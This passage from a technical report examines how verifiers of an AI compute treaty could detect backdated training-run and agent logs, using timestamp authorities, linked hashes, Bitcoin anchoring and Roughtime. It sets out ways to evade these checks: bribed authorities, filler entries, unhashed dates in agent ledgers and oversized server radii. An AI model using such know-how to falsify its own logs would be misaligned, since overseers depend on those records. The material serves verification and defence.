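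They collected 3,735 grants to chief executives between 29 August 2002 and 30 November 2004. They left out grants made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, since companies had probably scheduled those in advance. For each grant they calculated the "abnormal return", the difference between the share's actual return and the return a standard model predicted from movements in the wider market.

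The comparison with earlier years included only companies in a database of large firms that covered both periods. In the 30 trading days up to the grant date, these companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −5.6 percent under the old rules and −1.0 percent under the new ones. In the 30 days afterwards, the averages were +3.7 and +1.0 percent. The abnormal gain on the first day after the grant fell by almost 80 percent, from 1.26 percent under the old rules to 0.27 percent under the new ones.

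Some of the pattern remained, and Heron and Lie split the grants under the new rules by how quickly executives had reported them:

| Trading days from grant to report | Number of grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 670 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| 2 | about 1,860 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| 3 | 546 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than 3 | 663 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

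Neither figure in the first row differs significantly from zero. The last row shows a larger rise after the grant than the large companies had before the reform, but it includes many smaller companies, whose more volatile shares make backdating more profitable.

Heron and Lie conclude that backdating caused most or all of the earlier pattern. They considered whether the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which came shortly before the new rule, had made companies more careful. That could explain part of the overall decline but not why the remaining pattern depended on the reporting delay. However, backdating can itself make a report look late. If a company decides on 15 July to date a grant 1 July and reports it that day, the grant appears in the data as two weeks late. The table therefore doesn't prove that slow paperwork leads people to cheat, though it does give a verifier good reason to look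 closely at late records.

Executives also missed the deadline for 21 percent of the grants. In a later paper, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie estimated how many unscheduled grants companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated. The share fell from 23.0 percent before the reform to 10.0 percent afterwards, but it was still 19.9 percent among grants reported late. The earlier paper recommends requiring a report on the day of the grant or the next day, and enforcing that rule.

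Federal authorities had begun to investigate individual companies before the research became widely known. Heron and Lie cite an SEC complaint against the software company Peregrine, whose option administrator looked back over the months between board meetings for the day with the lowest share price. According to the SEC, this understated expenses by about 90 million dollars. In July 2006, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen* described the federal inquiry as the largest into corporate wrongdoing in three years. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on the subject cited Lie's estimate that 29 percent of firms granting options to top executives had manipulated at least one grant.

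### Who wrote the date and who saw the record

| Case | Date on which the rule relied | Who controlled it | When an outside party received the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 certificates | Start of validity | The certificate authority | A few drafts before signing; many certificates months later |
| Windows drivers | Issue date of the certificate and date of signing | The issuing authority and the signer | No deadline for the driver itself |
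| Stock options before 29 August 2002 | Date of the grant | The company | Up to about thirteen months later |
| Stock options from 29 August 2002 | Date of the grant | The company | Within two business days, if the executive obeyed |

In each case, the false date came from someone who gained by it. The reform of option reporting left that person in control of the date but removed most of the profit from lying, because an outsider received the record soon after the grant. This is the best available evidence that prompt receipts reduce backdating in practice. However, it comes from companies under a single legal system, and Heron and Lie inferred the backdating from share prices because they could not observe it directly.

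Timestamping records promptly would achieve less for a training run than for a certificate or a stock option. The SHA-1 rule banned certificates themselves, so proof of when WoSign signed one shows whether it broke the rule. A stock option likewise exists only through a company's decision and the documents that record it. A training run happens on chips, separately from any record of it, so a record can be timestamped promptly and still be false.

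A verifier also could not rely on statistics as Heron and Lie did. They had thousands of grants, so they could show that backdating was common without proving that any one date was false. A treaty might cover only a few dozen runs above 1e26 FLOP, and the verifier would have to reach a conclusion about each.

### When a state controls the records

WoSign could do little to resist, because browser makers could make its certificates useless by rejecting them in a software update. American companies had to answer to the SEC and the courts. A state, however, can keep investigators out, run its own forensic inquiry and reject the verdict.

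Russia's handling of data from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory shows how this can happen. In 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) readmitted its Russian counterpart, RUSADA, on condition that WADA receive the laboratory's authentic data for 2011 to 2015. WADA obtained a copy in January 2019. Its investigators found that the Russian authorities had deleted and altered parts of the data after agreeing to hand them over, and had planted messages to incriminate a whistleblower (WADA, 2021). According to a report by WADA's review committee, quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, the authorities had backdated computer systems and files so that the data would seem untouched since 2015.

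According to Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), changes to laboratory records that appeared to date from 12 November 2015 took place in December 2018. "It almost worked", the committee wrote, and only advanced forensic analysis exposed it. At the time, the laboratory was officially a crime scene supervised by a police agency that the Russian president controlled. A seal is therefore weak evidence that the records inside are untouched when the suspect's own government guards it.

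RUSADA attributed the changes to routine maintenance and unstable systems, and argued that it was not responsible for people in a laboratory it did not control. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected both arguments. It held that the rules would be ineffective if a national agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government. A treaty would need a similar provision to stop a state from escaping responsibility for a false log by blaming a private operator.

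The court found the manipulation proven even by a strict standard, but it cut the proposed sanctions from four years to two and limited them to fewer events. RUSADA (2021) strongly disagreed with the findings, although it did not challenge the award.

The court ruled almost two years after WADA copied the data. The illegal run in the running example takes 145 days, so if a ruling took that long, the operator would have the finished model well before it. WADA could at least exclude a country from competitions it wanted to enter. The parties to an AI treaty might have no comparable leverage over a powerful state, and a threat like Mozilla's would be much less effective.

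A rule based on receipts depends less on that threat. If the treaty exempts only runs whose records the verifier received by the cutoff, an operator gains nothing by inventing an earlier date afterwards. A state could still break the limit openly or train in secret, but it could no longer use a backdated log to claim that the run was exempt.

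## Timestamp authorities and linked timestamps

If only records received by the cutoff count, someone must receive them and vouch for when they arrived. The verifier could do this itself, but a state that distrusts the verifier would worry that it might record December's hashes as having arrived in January. An outside timestamp authority avoids that problem if neither side controls it. Companies already use such authorities to date contracts, software releases and laboratory notes.

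### How an authority issues a timestamp

Most timestamp authorities follow RFC 3161, an internet standard that Carlisle Adams and three colleagues wrote in 2001. An operator that wants to date a log checkpoint would use it as follows:

1. The operator's program computes the hash of the checkpoint and picks a nonce, usually a random 64-bit number.
2. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and the nonce. The checkpoint itself stays with the operator.
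3. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash any further.
4. The authority reads its clock and fills in a short record containing the hash, the time in UTC, the accuracy of that time, a serial number, the nonce and the policy under which it works.
5. It signs this record with a private key that it uses for nothing else, and returns the result, called a timestamp token.
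6. The operator's program verifies the signature, compares the hash and the nonce with the ones it sent, and checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.

The nonce protects the operator from an intruder on the network who answers with an old token for the same hash. It doesn't protect the verifier, because a dishonest operator chooses its own nonce. RFC 3161 requires serial numbers to be unique but doesn't require them to be consecutive, so a verifier can't infer from a gap that a token is missing.

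A timestamp token's accuracy is the margin of error around its time. If a token has a time of 10:00:00 and an accuracy of one second, the authority made it between 09:59:59 and 10:00:01. Two such tokens with times 1.5 seconds apart could therefore have been made in either order. Under RFC 3161, a client can rely on the order of two tokens only if the gap between their times exceeds the sum of their accuracies, or if the authority guarantees the order of all its tokens.

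A token shows that a hash existed no later than the stated time, since the authority could not have signed a hash it had not received. Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the token without contacting the authority, even years later. But the verifier has to trust that the authority's clock was right, its staff were honest and nobody else had its key. An authority whose clock is five minutes slow unintentionally backdates every token by five minutes.

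The verifier also learns about a token only when the operator presents it. An operator could obtain tokens for a thousand different declarations and present only one, so a treaty that uses tokens still needs the single official log described earlier.

### The presumption in European law

A court has to decide how much to trust a timestamp. In the European Union, the eIDAS regulation of 2014 governs that decision for "qualified" timestamps, which come from providers that a national supervisory body has approved. The time must come from an accurate source linked to UTC, and the provider must sign or seal the timestamp. Providers undergo an audit at least every two years.

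Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data attached to them are intact, so anyone who disputes the date has to prove it wrong. They do not presume that what the document says is true. A court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it gets no presumption and may have to show that the provider was reliable.

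A treaty could copy the presumption, which would save both sides from arguing about routine dates but would put the burden of proof on the verifier in the cases that matter most. If the authority is in the operator's country and supervised by its government, the verifier will rarely have evidence that the authority lied. A 2024 amendment created a different presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order of entries, which is easier to protect than a date.

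### An authority that helps its client

The main weakness of a timestamp authority is that it can collude with a client to misdate a document. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, described this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), ten years before RFC 3161. The paper starts with a simple service that keeps a dated copy of every client's document. It then has the client send only a hash, which keeps the document private and saves storage, and has the service return a signed reply, so the client need not rely on the service's records. The service can still collude with a client after both changes.

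In the running example, the operator could bribe an authority on 20 January to issue a token dated 15 December. No test could distinguish that token from one issued in December. A thief who copied the authority's private key could create such tokens without an accomplice, for any date in the key's lifetime.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a stolen key. They suggest that an archive of all the tokens the authority issued might make it possible to tell genuine ones from forgeries. Alternatively, they suggest that clients could obtain tokens from two authorities. Without either safeguard, the theft also harms honest operators, because a verifier can no longer rely on any token signed with that key.

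### Linking each stamp to the one before

Haber and Stornetta's first answer takes away the authority's freedom to insert a stamp into the past. The authority keeps a running value, the link, and updates it with every request. In simplified form, if $y_n$ is the hash in request $n$ and $t_n$ the time,

$$L_n = H(L_{n-1} \,\|\, t_n \,\|\, y_n)$$

Each client's signed certificate includes the link, so it depends on all earlier requests and affects all later ones.

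A toy hash function makes this easy to follow by hand. Multiply the previous link by 7, add the new value, and keep the last two digits. (The toy version leaves out the time.) Suppose the authority prints its current link in a newspaper every Sunday, printed 42 on 12 December 2027, and stamps four values in the following week:

| Day | Value | Calculation | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 December | 15 | 7 × 42 + 15 = 309 | 09 |
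| Tuesday 14 December | 60 | 7 × 9 + 60 = 123 | 23 |
| Thursday 16 December | 08 | 7 × 23 + 8 = 169 | 69 |
| Friday 17 December | 31 | 7 × 69 + 31 = 514 | 14 |

On Sunday 19 December, the newspaper prints 14. On 20 January, the operator bribes the authority to add the value 55, dated Wednesday 15 December. The new entry goes after Tuesday's, which gives 7 × 23 + 55 = 216 and a link of 16. Thursday's link becomes 20 and Friday's becomes 71. The forgery fails because every library copy of the newspaper still shows 14.

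The forger could defeat the toy function by following 55 with a filler entry of 11, which gives 7 × 16 + 11 = 123 and brings the link back to 23, so all later links match again. A real function must prevent this. With SHA-256, finding a suitable filler would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

If the operator had offered the bribe on Saturday 18 December, the authority could have inserted the entry and recalculated the week's values, because nobody had yet printed 14. The authority can therefore forge an entry only before the next value is widely published. With weekly publication, even a completely corrupt authority can backdate an entry by at most seven days.

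Other clients may narrow the gap further. Thursday's client has a signed certificate with the link 69, which anyone can check against the forged chain to find the contradiction. Haber and Stornetta's original scheme relied on this kind of check. The authority tells each client who came next, so a sceptic can go to that client, then to the one after, and continue until satisfied. To cheat, the authority would need a run of false clients longer than the sceptic is willing to follow. Because some clients lose their files, Haber and Stornetta also propose linking each stamp to several neighbours.

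Linking also prevents an authority from preparing stamps for future dates, because those stamps would have to contain links to requests it has not yet received.

Certificates from neighbouring requests are useful for checking a timestamp only if the clients holding them are independent. A commercial authority has thousands of unrelated clients, but an authority set up for a treaty might serve a few dozen data centres. If six consecutive requests came from companies in one country, that country's government could ask all six to replace their certificates. Frequent publication therefore matters more for a treaty authority.

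### Witnesses chosen by the hash

Haber and Stornetta's second scheme has no central authority. Members of a large group agree to sign hashes and the current time on request. The client feeds its document's hash into a public pseudorandom generator, whose output selects $k$ members. The client sends them the hash, and their $k$ signatures form the timestamp.

A client that wants a false date needs all $k$ selected members to lie. The document's hash determines the selection, so the client can't choose corrupt members, but it can change an unimportant part of the document and try again with the new hash. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the group is corrupt, the client needs an average of $\varepsilon^{-k}$ attempts.

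$k$ has to be large to withstand a state. If one member in ten is corrupt and $k = 10$, the forger needs ten billion attempts, which takes an ordinary processor under three hours at a million hashes a second. With $k = 20$, the same processor would need about three million years. But if 30 percent of members are corrupt, even $k = 20$ requires only about 29 billion attempts, or eight hours.

Offline members make forgery easier. If each member is online 95 percent of the time, all twenty will be available for only about 36 percent of requests, so a practical system would have to accept, say, fifteen signatures out of twenty. A forger who controls 30 percent of the group then needs only about 23,000 attempts. The scheme also assumes that each participant is a separate person or organisation, but a government could register thousands of participants. It suits a large, open community better than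 a treaty between a few powerful states.

### Newspapers and Bitcoin

In 1992, Haber and Stornetta, with Dave Bayer, showed how to combine many timestamp requests in a Merkle tree so that a single published value covers all of them. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, offered linking as a commercial service and in 1995 began printing such a value every week in the classified notices of *The New York Times*. A forger would have to replace the newspaper in libraries all over the world to change an old value.

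Bitcoin publishes more often. Its users send transactions to thousands of computers, and "miners" compete to bundle them into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before. A miner has to make an enormous number of attempts to find a block whose hash falls below a very small target. Anyone can place a 32-byte hash in a transaction. The service OpenTimestamps collects hashes from many users in a Merkle tree and puts only the root in the blockchain, so users pay nothing.

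To insert a hash into a 36-day-old block, a forger would have to redo the work for that block and about 5,200 later ones faster than all other miners extend the real chain. This protection doesn't depend on any company's honesty or on a secret key.

The date in a block is much less reliable than its position. The miner sets the date, and other computers accept it if it is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times and no more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. That median is usually about an hour old, so a miner could find a block at 00:20 on 1 January and date it 23:25 on 31 December. Some blocks have earlier dates than the blocks they follow. OpenTimestamps shows its users only the day.

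An error of an hour is serious when the cutoff is midnight. The verifier can avoid most of it by running its own Bitcoin node and recording when each block arrives. The block proves which hashes it contained, and the verifier's clock supplies the time. Hashes that miss a block have to wait for the next one, as Gracia's late research plans may have done. An operator that relies on Bitcoin should therefore not wait until the last hour before the cutoff to make its final timestamp.

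### Renewing old stamps

A dispute about a record could arise decades after the cutoff, when the cryptography in its timestamp may no longer be secure. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which nearly all timestamp authorities use today. NIST's draft plan for replacing them would end their approved use after 2035. Anyone who can compute an authority's private key from its public key can forge a token dated 2027.

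An operator can keep a timestamp reliable by renewing it before its algorithm fails. The operator submits the hash of the record and its token to an authority that uses a stronger algorithm. The new token shows that the old one existed before anyone could forge it. A renewal obtained after the failure does not show this, because the old token might itself be a forgery.

The IETF's standard *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of renewal. If only the signature algorithm is weakening, stamping the old token again is enough. If the hash function is weakening, someone has to hash the original records again with a stronger function, because a forger might otherwise construct a different record that matches the old hash. A verifier that holds only hashes cannot do this, so a treaty would have to require operators to keep the full records and rehash them when asked, and specify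 what happens if an operator claims to have lost them.

The signatures on agent logs have the same problem. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric so that an operator can switch to a quantum-resistant signature without changing the record format. But a verifier that accepts every listed algorithm is only as secure as the weakest one, so he wants the verifier to set its own fixed list of the algorithms it accepts and reject records signed only with a retired algorithm.

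Hash values published in a newspaper or the Bitcoin chain depend on hash functions, not signatures, so they would survive a quantum attack on signatures without renewal. This is a good reason to combine them with ordinary signed timestamp tokens.

### Time in a witness's cosignature

An RFC 3161 authority receives only a hash and keeps no record of the client, so it would stamp two contradictory versions of an operator's log a minute apart without detecting the conflict. The witnesses in the *tlog cosignature* specification detect such conflicts because each keeps the last checkpoint it signed for every log.

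When the log has grown from 5,000 to 5,400 entries, its operator sends the witness the new checkpoint and a Merkle proof that the first 5,000 entries are unchanged. The witness checks the proof, adds the time from its own clock in whole seconds, and signs the checkpoint and time together.

By signing, the witness states that it had seen no larger consistent version of the log by then, and the signature gives the verifier a latest possible time for all 5,400 entries. It also makes a late addition easier to spot. Suppose the witness signed a checkpoint with 5,000 entries on 18 January, and entry 5,001 is dated 15 December. The operator either held the entry back for more than a month or wrote it in January. The witness can't tell which, and it will sign the longer log anyway because it never reads the entries. But the verifier has a specific entry to ask about.

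Several witnesses are better than one if the verifier has a rule for combining their times. Suppose three witnesses sign a checkpoint with the times 10:00:05, 10:00:07 and 10:04:00, and the verifier assumes that at most one is dishonest. Then at least one of the two earliest times comes from an honest witness, so the checkpoint existed by 10:00:07. Using the earliest time would let a single dishonest witness backdate the log.

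### Stamping an agent log once a minute

A busy group of AI agents might take 10,000 actions a minute, or 14.4 million a day. Requesting a timestamp token for each action would be slow and would show the authority how active the agents were. Instead, the logging program can collect a minute's entries in a Merkle tree, add the previous minute's root, and have the authority timestamp the new root. An ordinary processor can do the hashing in about a fiftieth of a second. To prove later that an action was in the tree, the operator needs 14 hashes (448 bytes) and the token.

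This requires 1,440 tokens a day. A token with its certificates is a few kilobytes, so a year of tokens fits in a few gigabytes. Sending complete records to an outside party would be much harder. In one of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, 314 machines uploaded sealed records of agent runs to a single server. The server accepted about 60 records a second regardless of how many machines were sending. At the heaviest load, half of the uploads took more than 20 seconds, although none were lost.

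Batching makes timestamps less precise. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that it saves money and reveals less but weakens the immediacy of the evidence. An entry dated 12:00:01 might have been written at 12:00:58, and the token for 12:01:00 would look the same. Readers must also trust the operator for the order of entries within that minute. If the authority is unavailable at 12:01, the next token also covers the missed minute, because each tree includes the previous root, but the bound on when those entries were written is a minute looser.

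Bindschaedler and colleagues close a batch after a fixed number of entries, 100 in their main configuration. At 10,000 actions a minute, this would produce a stamp every 0.6 seconds. But an agent that acts once an hour would take about four days to fill a batch, and the operator could rewrite everything in it until then. A treaty should therefore require stamps at fixed time intervals, even for a minute in which nothing happened.

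A fixed schedule also exposes delays. Bindschaedler and colleagues admit that an operator may hold back its stamps on purpose, and that detecting this takes an outside observer who watches their regularity. Brömme offers a simple measure for such an observer, the number of expected records that arrived divided by the number expected:

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

He warns that $N_{\text{expected}}$ must not come from the log itself, because missing records would then be left out of both the expected and the actual count. If a stamp is due every minute, a full day should have 1,440, so a verifier who holds 1,437 knows that three are missing, whatever the operator's log contains. The ratio cannot be used to detect actions that were never logged.

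Stamps on a public blockchain could be equally frequent. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each stamp requires and estimated its price under assumed fees. At those prices, one stamp a minute would cost about $1,200 a year on a cheap secondary network that settles on Ethereum and about $3.6 million a year on Ethereum itself.

### How the agent log designs of 2026 date their entries

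In the designs researchers published in 2026, a clock on the operator's side dates each log entry. The designs differ in how soon and how firmly they back that date with outside evidence.

In NovaFabric, the identifier of every event starts with the time in milliseconds on the machine that produced it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore says the order of events from different machines is only as trustworthy as their clocks, and he has entries refer directly to each other where one depends on another. When the system later seals the record of a run, it obtains an RFC 3161 token, which gives the seal a date from an outside source.

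That arrangement works for an agent that runs for ten minutes, but long jobs need timestamps while they are running. If an operator sealed a 145-day training run only at the end, its single token, dated June, would be no evidence of whether the run began in December or January.

NovaFabric's verification rejected records in which someone had changed a field, removed the seal or altered the timestamp token. The altered-token test is the only one in any of these papers that involves a timestamp. The tests did not include an operator that sets its clock back, records a run and then requests a genuine token. The design also assumes that the timestamp authority is honest.

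Bindschaedler and colleagues require an outside timestamp in their full configuration, where a small program on a blockchain stores the root of each batch with the time of the block. They tested it on the secondary network Base, where a single company's computer, the sequencer, currently orders the transactions and dates the blocks. They discuss the sequencer as a threat to availability, but until its blocks settle on Ethereum, it is also a single clock that the verifier has to trust.

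Their experiments show why the newest entries need a timestamp soonest. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry existed to reveal them. None of the attacks involved a false date. A random number generator produced all the dates in the synthetic logs, and the recorder processed them as it would any other dates.

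The same paper compares blockchains with timestamp authorities and public logs, but it does not measure the alternatives. The one decisive advantage it finds for blockchains is that the two sides of a dispute need not have agreed in advance on whom to trust. Parties to a treaty can agree in advance, and Bindschaedler and colleagues think an authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler in that situation.

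*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen programs already in use for running AI agents, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. None did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the program itself wrote. A verifier who received such logs today would have only the operator's clock as evidence of when events happened.

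As a remedy, they built a separate ledger that records the agent program's traffic with the model, the processes the program starts, and the files it changes. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one under RFC 3161. This is the outside log that flagged all 28 falsified runs in the experiment Zhao cites. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

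The hash of each ledger row covers its number, writer, type and content, but not its time. The database administrator could therefore change every date, and the hash chain and the token would still verify. Dai and colleagues disclose this and note that the fix is tiny. They consider the gap harmless because only the operator has the rights to change the dates and they assume the operator is honest, which a treaty verifier can't do. Even without the fix, frequent timestamps would limit the damage, because each token sets a latest possible time for all the rows it covers, whatever dates they contain.

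Dai and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't depend on the operator. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. They compared only the contents, but a provider that also recorded when each call arrived could supply receipt times for an agent's actions at no extra cost. This would not help if the operator under investigation also runs the model, as a large AI company would.

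In another 2026 design, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's Notarized Agents, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form to a log with witness cosignatures. The witnesses' clocks then provide a date that the agent's operator does not control. The method is promising for agents that book, buy or send things, but a training job inside one data centre may call no outside service for weeks, so it would produce no receipts.

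Standards are at an earlier stage. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, that defines a common format for agents' audit trails. The format chains entries by hash and makes signatures optional, but neither hash chaining nor a signature shows when an entry was written. They report that the format has no blockchain anchoring and that nobody has evaluated it.

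Brömme's proposal is conceptual and includes no tests. It records event time and receipt time in separate fields. The first holds the time that the local system reports, and the second identifies the batch in which an outside service received the hash.

| Design | Source of the date in an entry | Outside evidence | Reported test involving dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Clock of the machine that ran the agent | RFC 3161 token when the record is sealed | Altered token rejected |
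| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The operator's recorder | Block time for each batch | None |
| Dai and colleagues | The ledger's own clock, left out of the hash | RFC 3161 token for the latest row | None |
| Brömme | The local system | Any external anchor | None |

A suitable test would be easy to run. An experimenter could set the recorder's clock back 36 days, let an agent work for an hour, obtain genuine stamps throughout, and run the verification program on the resulting log. Every hash and signature would be valid, so the program would pass the test only if it compared the date of each entry with the stamp above it and reported a gap of 36 days where the rules allow one minute.

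## Roughtime and evidence against a lying time server

A timestamp can expose a false entry only if the clock behind it is right. If a verifier suspects that a time server gives false dates, other states will want proof before they act on the accusation, but the protocols that set most computer clocks do not provide any.

### What ordinary network time cannot prove

Replies in the Network Time Protocol (NTP) are normally unsigned. Suppose that on 20 January a server sends a data centre's machines a reply dated 15 December. An engineer may notice the error from other clocks and save the reply, but the saved copy doesn't prove that the server sent the wrong date. The engineer could have fabricated it, or anyone on the network path could have altered the reply before it arrived.

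Network Time Security (NTS) protects time messages in transit. The client opens an encrypted connection to the server, checks the server's certificate and agrees on secret keys with it. Both sides then use those keys to compute a check value for each time message. Obleukhov (2026) announced in *NTS* that Meta's public time service now supports this protocol, so a device can verify that the time came from Meta and that nobody modified it on the way.

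Authentication protects the client from outsiders, but Malhotra, Langley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Roughtime* that an authenticated server still has full control over the time it sends. The client also can't prove to anyone else that the server lied, because they share secret keys and the client could have produced the message and its check value alone.

A Khronos client instead keeps a pool of several hundred NTP servers and queries a random sample of them. It discards the highest third and the lowest third of the answers and averages the rest if they agree closely. A few false servers therefore have little effect on the client's clock. But Khronos uses ordinary NTP replies, so a client that identifies a false server cannot prove to others that the server lied.

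### A signed reply to a new request

Roughtime is a protocol that gives the client evidence it can show to others. Engineers at Google published the first version in 2016, and the IETF has approved the version in *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026). The protocol is also designed for computers that have lost track of the date. Such a computer can't tell whether a website's certificate has expired, so it can't safely start using NTS, which relies on the same kind of certificate. Roughtime avoids this problem because the client starts with a list of servers and their public keys.

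The client sends a request containing a 32-byte nonce, which should be random. The server's signed reply depends on that nonce, so the server must have made the reply after receiving the request.

The reply gives the time as a midpoint (MIDP) and a radius (RADI), both in seconds. The radius is a margin of error, like the accuracy in an RFC 3161 token. Together they form a claim that the true time was within that margin of the midpoint when the server processed the request. Ladd and Dansarie stress that a valid signature proves only that the server made this claim.

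Servers report radii of a few seconds partly because of leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to UTC at the end of June or December. Roughtime counts the seconds since 1970 as if every day had 86,400 of them, so it cannot represent the extra second unambiguously. Servers must allow for this in the radius, and a server without leap second information should use a radius of at least 3 seconds. The cutoff in the running example falls at the end of December, so this could matter for records made just before it.

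Signing every reply separately would take a busy server a lot of computation. The server can instead collect many requests in a Merkle tree, sign only the root together with the time, and send each client the hashes that link its request to the root. In an example from int08h's *Scalable, Lie-Detecting Timeserving with Roughtime*, a batch of 64 requests adds six hashes to each reply. The example uses an older format, in which the six hashes take up 384 of the reply's 744 bytes. The current format has shorter hashes, so the same batch adds 192 bytes.

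A server also has a long-term key, which identifies it, and a delegated key, which the machine on the internet uses to sign replies. The owner can keep the long-term key's private half offline. The long-term key signs a certificate that gives the earliest and latest times at which the delegated key is valid, and clients must reject a reply whose midpoint falls outside them. In an example from Ladd and Dansarie, the delegated keys are valid for about 37 days. If an attacker breaks into the machine, the owner can replace the delegated key and keep the server's identity.

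### Querying several servers in a chain

Two signed replies with different dates don't prove that either is wrong, since the client might have requested them on different days. To prove a contradiction, the client also has to show which reply came first.

Roughtime establishes the order through the nonces. The client picks at least three servers at random from its list, which must include at least three working servers run by different parties. It sends the first server a random nonce. For every later request, it computes the nonce from the reply it has just received:

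$$\text{nonce}_{k+1} = H(\text{reply}_k \,\|\, \text{rand}_{k+1})$$

Here $H$ is the first 32 bytes of a SHA-512 hash, and $\text{rand}_{k+1}$ is a new random 32-byte value. Nobody can compute this nonce before reply $k$ exists, so reply $k+1$ must come later. The random value stops the server that sent reply $k$ from recognising the client's next nonce elsewhere.

The client then compares every earlier reply $i$ with every later reply $j$. The replies are consistent if

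$$\text{MIDP}_i - \text{RADI}_i \le \text{MIDP}_j + \text{RADI}_j$$

The left side is the earliest time at which server $i$ could have processed its request, according to its reply. The right side is the latest such time for server $j$. If the left side is greater, the later reply has an earlier time even after allowing for both margins of error, so at least one of the two replies is false.

Ladd and Dansarie require the client to query the servers twice in the same order. A single pass can miss a false server, because the test detects a slow clock only if a correct reply came before the slow one, and a fast clock only if a correct reply came after the fast one. With two passes, each server replies both before and after every other server.

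### A server that is a day slow

Suppose a client queries servers A, B and C one second apart, starting at 10:00:00 on 15 December 2027. A's clock is exactly a day slow, B's and C's are correct, and all three servers use a radius of 3 seconds.

| Reply | Server | True time | Earliest time according to the reply | Latest time according to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 December, 10:00:00 | 14 December, 09:59:57 | 14 December, 10:00:03 |
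| 2 | B | 15 December, 10:00:01 | 15 December, 09:59:58 | 15 December, 10:00:04 |
| 3 | C | 15 December, 10:00:02 | 15 December, 09:59:59 | 15 December, 10:00:05 |
| 4 | A | 15 December, 10:00:03 | 14 December, 10:00:00 | 14 December, 10:00:06 |
| 5 | B | 15 December, 10:00:04 | 15 December, 10:00:01 | 15 December, 10:00:07 |
| 6 | C | 15 December, 10:00:05 | 15 December, 10:00:02 | 15 December, 10:00:08 |

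After the first pass, the client has found nothing wrong. Replies 1, 2 and 3 would look the same if all three clocks were right and the client had waited a day between the first two requests.

Reply 3 puts the time at no earlier than 09:59:59 on 15 December. Server A made reply 4 after that, but reply 4 puts the time at no later than 10:00:06 on 14 December. The pair of replies 3 and 4 therefore fails the test, and so does the pair of replies 2 and 4. The other thirteen pairs pass.

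### The malfeasance report

The client can now assemble what Ladd and Dansarie call a malfeasance report, a text file that lists the replies in the order they arrived. For each reply, the file contains the server's long-term public key, the complete request, the complete reply and the random value the client used to compute the nonce. The first reply needs no random value because its nonce did not depend on an earlier reply. The report for the six replies above would be about 12 kilobytes long.

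Anyone can check this file without trusting the client. The reader verifies the signatures, recomputes each nonce from the reply before it, and applies the ordering test. A client can't frame an honest server by altering the dates, because it can't forge the signatures. It also can't swap two replies, because the later request contains a hash of the earlier reply.

The client must not report a reply with an invalid signature. Servers are supposed to send a few such replies on purpose, some with wrong times, so that faulty client software fails early and its makers fix it. Servers must never send a wrong time with a valid signature.

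*Misbehaving server* (Terashima, 2019) presents a contradictory chain of replies in which the clock of a volunteer's server, tictock.mixmin.net, went from 6 July back to 4 July. Terashima called it, to his knowledge, the first "in the wild" proof of a misbehaving server, and he had no reason to suspect malice. He emailed the server's owner on 9 July 2019, received no answer, and posted the evidence to a mailing list six days later. The case shows that the method can detect a fault in practice, but nobody has yet reported using it to catch a deliberate lie by a state.

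### Which server was wrong

A failed pair proves that at least one of two servers gave a false time, but not which one. According to Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem*, the client needs more chained requests to find out. In the example, B and C agree with each other and contradict A, which suggests that A is wrong, but the same six replies would result if the true date were 14 December and B and C were both a day fast. Choosing between these explanations depends on how likely B and C are to share a fault or an interest, which cryptography can't determine.

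Ladd and Dansarie's own sample report shows how easily a reader can name the wrong server. It contains three replies. Once decoded, the second and third have the same time, 18:26:11 UTC on 15 March 2026, and the first is exactly a day later. The first server is therefore inconsistent with the other two, but the accompanying text names the third. This is probably just a slip in the example, but a treaty body that relied on that text would have removed the wrong server.

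Google envisaged an auditor that would confirm the contradiction in an uploaded chain and pass it to people for analysis. The approved specification defines the report format and lets a server list include an address for sending reports, but it doesn't say who reviews them, what standard of proof they apply or how they remove a server. Ladd and Dansarie suggest that a "court of human observers" in an online forum might be enough, but they warn that maintaining the list and judging violations are essential for security. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on these procedures in advance.

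### Lies that the test misses

Small lies can pass the check. In the example, if B and C are exactly right, A could be up to 7 seconds slow without failing, because the two radii add up to 6 seconds and reply 4 came one second after reply 3. An error that small wouldn't help an operator backdate a run by 36 days, but it could matter for a record made seconds before midnight.

A server can also avoid contradiction by declaring a very large radius. With a radius of 40 days, a midpoint 36 days in the past is consistent with correct replies from other servers, because the true time still falls within the declared range. A treaty should therefore set a maximum radius, perhaps 10 seconds, and exclude replies that exceed it.

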